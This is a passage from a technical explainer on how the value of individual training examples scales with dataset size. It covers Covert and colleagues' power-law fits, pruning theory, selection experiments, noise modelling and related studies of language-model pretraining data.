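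They chose ten dataset sizes between 100 and 1,000, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. For each review and size, they drew 1,000 random training sets and measured how much adding the review changed the cross-entropy loss on 1,000 test examples, which gave 10 million marginal contributions in total. For each review, they averaged the 1,000 values at each size and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the ten averages.

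They repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and MiniBooNE, a set of particle-physics measurements. They also used two other kinds of classifier, a small two-layer neural network and a support vector machine (SVM). For these they measured 200 examples and used 5,000 random training sets at each size because the contributions were noisier. The table gives the overall R² of the fitted lines for the average contributions.

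| Dataset | Logistic regression | Neural network | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniBooNE | 0.993 | 0.963 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.944 | 0.942 | 0.963 |
| IMDB | 0.985 | 0.956 | 0.946 |

The lines fit well, but each uses two parameters to fit ten averages, and the dataset sizes span only a factor of ten. Many smooth curves look straight on log-log axes over such a short range.

The law fitted some examples poorly. Most of them had very small contributions, which are hard to distinguish from noise. The R² values moved closer to 1 as the number of random training sets per size increased from 100 to 10,000, so noise probably explains much of the misfit, but it may not explain all of it. The law can't describe an example that helps in small datasets but hurts in large ones, because c(z)/k^α(z) always has the same sign as c(z).

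The fitted exponents varied widely, but the most common values were between 1 and 1.5. By the λ + 1 rule, these values correspond to an aggregate data exponent between 0 and 0.5, a range that includes the Chinchilla exponents. The histograms of exponents leave out every example with an R² below 0.8, so they give little information about the examples with the smallest effects.

The law was less accurate when extrapolated. Covert and colleagues fitted it to the contributions of IMDB reviews at dataset sizes up to 1,000, then predicted contributions at sizes up to ten times larger. The predicted ranking of the reviews stayed fairly accurate, but the R² soon fell because the real contributions shrank faster than predicted. The fits are therefore more reliable for ranking examples than for estimating the size of their contributions.

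### Why some examples keep their value longer

In logistic regression, the exponent was strongly related to an example's distance from the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one answer to the other. Examples near the boundary tended to have lower exponents, so their value fell more slowly as the dataset grew. Covert and colleagues suggest that almost any example helps a model with little data find roughly where the boundary lies, but that only nearby examples help refine it after that.

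Theoretical work on data pruning, the deliberate removal of part of a dataset, also suggests that an example's value depends on dataset size. Sorscher and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, predicted that keeping only the hardest examples should help when the original dataset is large and hurt when it is small. Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, analysed a linear classifier trained on P examples with N inputs each, where the hardest examples are those closest to the decision boundary. When P is much larger than N, the best strategy is to keep only the 2N hardest examples. With 40 inputs and 40,000 examples, that means discarding all but 80. The error then falls as 1/P, whereas the error of a squared-error fit to all the data falls as 1/P^0.5.

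That result assumes correct labels and an accurate way of finding the hard examples. When P is much smaller than N, Dohmatob finds that it can be best to keep a fraction of the easiest examples instead, and with a poor measure of difficulty it can be best to discard nothing.

Covert and colleagues also derived exponents for simple models. In linear regression, the expected contribution is approximately

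(2σ² − ε²) × leverage / k²,

where σ² is the usual variance of the noise in the labels, ε is the error in this example's label, and leverage measures how unusual its inputs are. An unusual example thus has a larger effect, for good or ill, and one whose label error exceeds about 1.4σ makes the model worse. The exponent of 2 agrees with the aggregate rule, because the excess loss in linear regression falls as 1/k.

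For a broader class of models that includes logistic regression, the leading term in a single example's contribution falls as 1/k or 1/k^1.5. The 1/k rate applies when the best parameters for the test set differ slightly from the best ones for the whole population, as they do with any finite test set. Some training examples then move the model towards the test set's best parameters, and others move it away. These 1/k effects cancel in the average over all examples, so an individual example's exponent near 1 may partly reflect the choice of test set.

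The exponent also depends on the model, so an exponent measured with one kind of model may not apply to another. The correlation between the exponents from two kinds of classifier ranged from 0.26 to 0.50 on IMDB and CIFAR-10, and from −0.04 to 0.18 on MiniBooNE.

### Adding examples to small and large datasets

If rankings change with dataset size, the best examples to add should depend on how many the dataset already contains. Covert and colleagues tested this by using the fitted laws to rank a pool of 1,000 examples by predicted value, once for datasets of 100 examples and once for datasets of 1,000. They added the top 20 from each ranking to random datasets of both sizes. The table shows the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over 1,000 repetitions.

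| Starting size and selection method | MiniBooNE | CIFAR-10 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, ranked for 100 | 0.47 | 3.28 | 2.22 |
| 100 examples, ranked for 1,000 | 0.21 | 1.99 | 0.88 |
| 100 examples, random choice | 0.44 | 2.01 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 examples, ranked for 100 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 examples, ranked for 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 examples, random choice | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

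On CIFAR-10 and IMDB, each ranking did best at the dataset size it was made for. The IMDB reviews chosen for a dataset of 1,000 were slightly worse than random ones when added to a dataset of 100. At the smaller size, the gains had standard deviations of around 1 percentage point between repetitions, but averaging 1,000 independent repetitions reduces the uncertainty in the mean to about 0.03 points, far less than the differences on CIFAR-10 and IMDB.

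The MiniBooNE results are weaker evidence. Examples ranked for a dataset size of 100 barely beat random ones at that size, and the two rankings did equally well at 1,000. A second experiment, which added 50 examples to datasets of 200 and 2,000, gave similar results on CIFAR-10 and IMDB. On MiniBooNE, random examples did better than either ranking at a size of 200, gaining 0.44 points compared with 0.33 for the ranking made for that size.

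The ranking predicts an example's value in a random dataset, so it doesn't account for overlap among the chosen examples. Twenty near-duplicates could each rank highly but together add little. A practical selection method would need to account for what is already in the dataset as well as its size.

### Estimating the noise at each size

Ten million measurements for 1,000 reviews is far too many for routine use. Individual contributions are also very noisy, and the same review often helps in one random training set and harms in another. Harmful contributions are negative and so have no logarithm, which means a straight-line fit to logarithms works only after heavy averaging.

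Covert and colleagues therefore fit individual contributions directly. They assume that the contributions of an example at size k follow a normal distribution with

- mean c/k^α
- variance σ²/k^β.

The second line is a separate scaling law for the noise. Fitting means finding the values of c, σ, α and β that make the observed contributions most probable. For fixed α and β, simple formulas give the best c and σ, so only the two exponents need a numerical search, as in variable projection for the Chinchilla formula. Between 100 and 1,000 contributions per example are enough for a good fit, compared with 10,000 in the first experiment. With only 10, the estimates can be very poor.

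In this fit, the squared residual of an observation at size k has a weight proportional to k^β. A penalty on the assumed noise prevents the fit from shrinking the weighted residuals simply by assuming very large noise. For logistic regression, β was mostly between 2 and 4, so the weight at 1,000 examples was 100 to 10,000 times the weight at 100. For the other two classifiers, β was mostly between 1 and 2.

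The Huber penalty also reduces the influence of some observations, but it selects them by their distance from the curve, giving less weight to those beyond the threshold δ. The variance model estimates how widely observations scatter at each size and uses that estimate to give all observations of that size the same weight. Both methods then adjust the curve using these weights. The table compares the two for β = 2, with the variance model's weights relative to those at a size of 1,000.

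| Dataset size | Distance from the curve | Huber weight | Variance-model weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5δ | 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 5δ | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.5δ | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 5δ | 0.2 | 1 |

The variance model gives small-scale observations less weight because more noise is expected at that scale, even when they lie exactly on the curve. It does not protect the fit from a bad observation at large scale, which keeps its full weight and can shift the curve substantially under a squared penalty. Dividing each residual by the expected noise at its scale and then applying a Huber penalty would address both small-scale noise and large-scale outliers.

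Small datasets still matter despite their low weight, because contributions are much larger there. Each observation gives its own estimate of c, and the best c is an average of these estimates, weighted by k^(β − 2α). With α = 1.25 and β = 1.5, an observation at a size of 100 counts ten times as much towards c as one at 1,000.

Applying this method to the loss of whole training runs would be harder. Covert and colleagues had many measurements at each size, so they could separate noise from a poor fit, but most scaling-law studies have only one run per setting. There is also less reason to expect the noise to shrink with scale. The effect of one example varies less as the dataset grows, whereas Kaplan and colleagues found about the same seed noise, in nats, at every model size. If that holds, β would be close to zero and the variance model would reduce to ordinary least squares.

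### Evidence from larger models

All of these experiments used small classifiers and training sets of at most about 10,000 examples. None involved pretraining a language model or varying the number of parameters. Covert and colleagues list large-scale deep learning as future work, and nobody seems to have published a direct test of their law in language-model pretraining since.

One likely reason is the compute needed for retraining, which *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) describes as prohibitive for measuring marginal contributions in datasets of that size. Noise is an even bigger obstacle. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, adding an average 1,000-token text to a billion-token dataset lowers the loss by about 4 × 10⁻⁷ nats. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the variation between seeds at 0.02 nats, about 50,000 times as large. If the noise in the runs with and without the text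 were independent, it would take around 5 billion pairs of runs to reduce the standard error to the size of the effect.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, estimated each text's contribution within a single training run of the smallest GPT-2 model by calculating how much the text's update lowered the loss on chosen validation text. For mathematical validation text, general web pages helped during the first few steps, then did harm, and finally had almost no effect. When the validation text came from the same broad collection as the training data, about 16% of the training texts had a negative total value. Removing them and retraining cut the steps needed to reach a loss of 3.75 by around 25%, which is good evidence that the estimates were informative.

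In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) measured how far each sequence of 2,048 tokens moved Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters towards their final parameters. Literature was more influential early in training, and science and technology text later. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the share of sequences that moved the model away from its final parameters was at most about 1% for most of the first half of training, then rose to between 8% and 10% near the end. This is a different kind of value from Covert and colleagues', because a sequence can bring the parameters closer to their final values without lowering the test loss.

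Hoogland (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, found that one example's influence on another can peak sharply or change sign during training, and a single power law cannot describe either pattern. Averaging over a whole test set might smooth out such changes, but in the GPT-2 experiment the influence of the web pages changed sign even when summed over many texts.

These three studies followed training time instead of comparing separate datasets. In one pass through the data, training time is related to dataset size because a model at a later step has seen more text. However, the learning rate also changes during training, and later updates can undo the effect of earlier ones. The studies therefore support the idea that the set of most useful examples changes, but they don't test whether each example's value follows a power law.

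The ranking of whole datasets can also change as compute increases. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared about 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text with five filtered versions, using models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters. The unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute but eventually gave the best for models with at least 330 million parameters. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text, or about 14 million tokens, so a run of 10 billion tokens would repeat the filtered text about 700 times and the unfiltered text about 15 times.

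Repetition can therefore explain much of this reversal. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) found a similar reversal in models that match images with captions. Their law starts from the same derivative of the aggregate curve as Covert and colleagues use, but makes a sample's value decay each time the model sees it again. In Covert and colleagues' experiments, rankings change because new examples are added to the dataset, even without repetition.

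Dataset size also had a different effect in the web-text experiments, where larger datasets delayed the point at which unfiltered text overtook one of the filtered versions. With a 1-billion-parameter model, this took about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Larger models reached this point sooner. Mohri and colleagues estimate that reaching it with a full collection of 240 trillion tokens would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs.

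*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) provides the best evidence for stable rankings. They trained language models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten datasets, increasing the number of tokens with model size. The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally correlated strongly with those of the largest models, even though the small ones used 1/175 of the compute. The correlation was weaker for the smallest models on two question-answering tests. A strong correlation still allows some pairs of datasets to swap ranks, and similar datasets are the most likely to do so.

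Khaddaj and colleagues compared single training examples only in image classifiers. On ImageNet, they used small models to estimate each training image's value, then used those estimates to predict how changing the largest model's training set would change its losses. The predictions had a correlation of at least 0.19 with the real losses, compared with 0.21 when the estimates came from the largest model itself. The size of the model used for the estimates therefore made little difference, but both correlations are low, and they didn't test whether an image's value changes with dataset size.

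Covert and colleagues suggest measuring the value of a fixed group of examples as the rest of the dataset grows, an intermediate test that might be feasible. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, adding 100 million average tokens to a dataset of 1 billion would lower the loss by 0.036 nats, nearly twice the seed noise. Adding them to 10 billion would lower it by only 0.0017 nats, so measuring how the value declines would still take hundreds of repeated runs.
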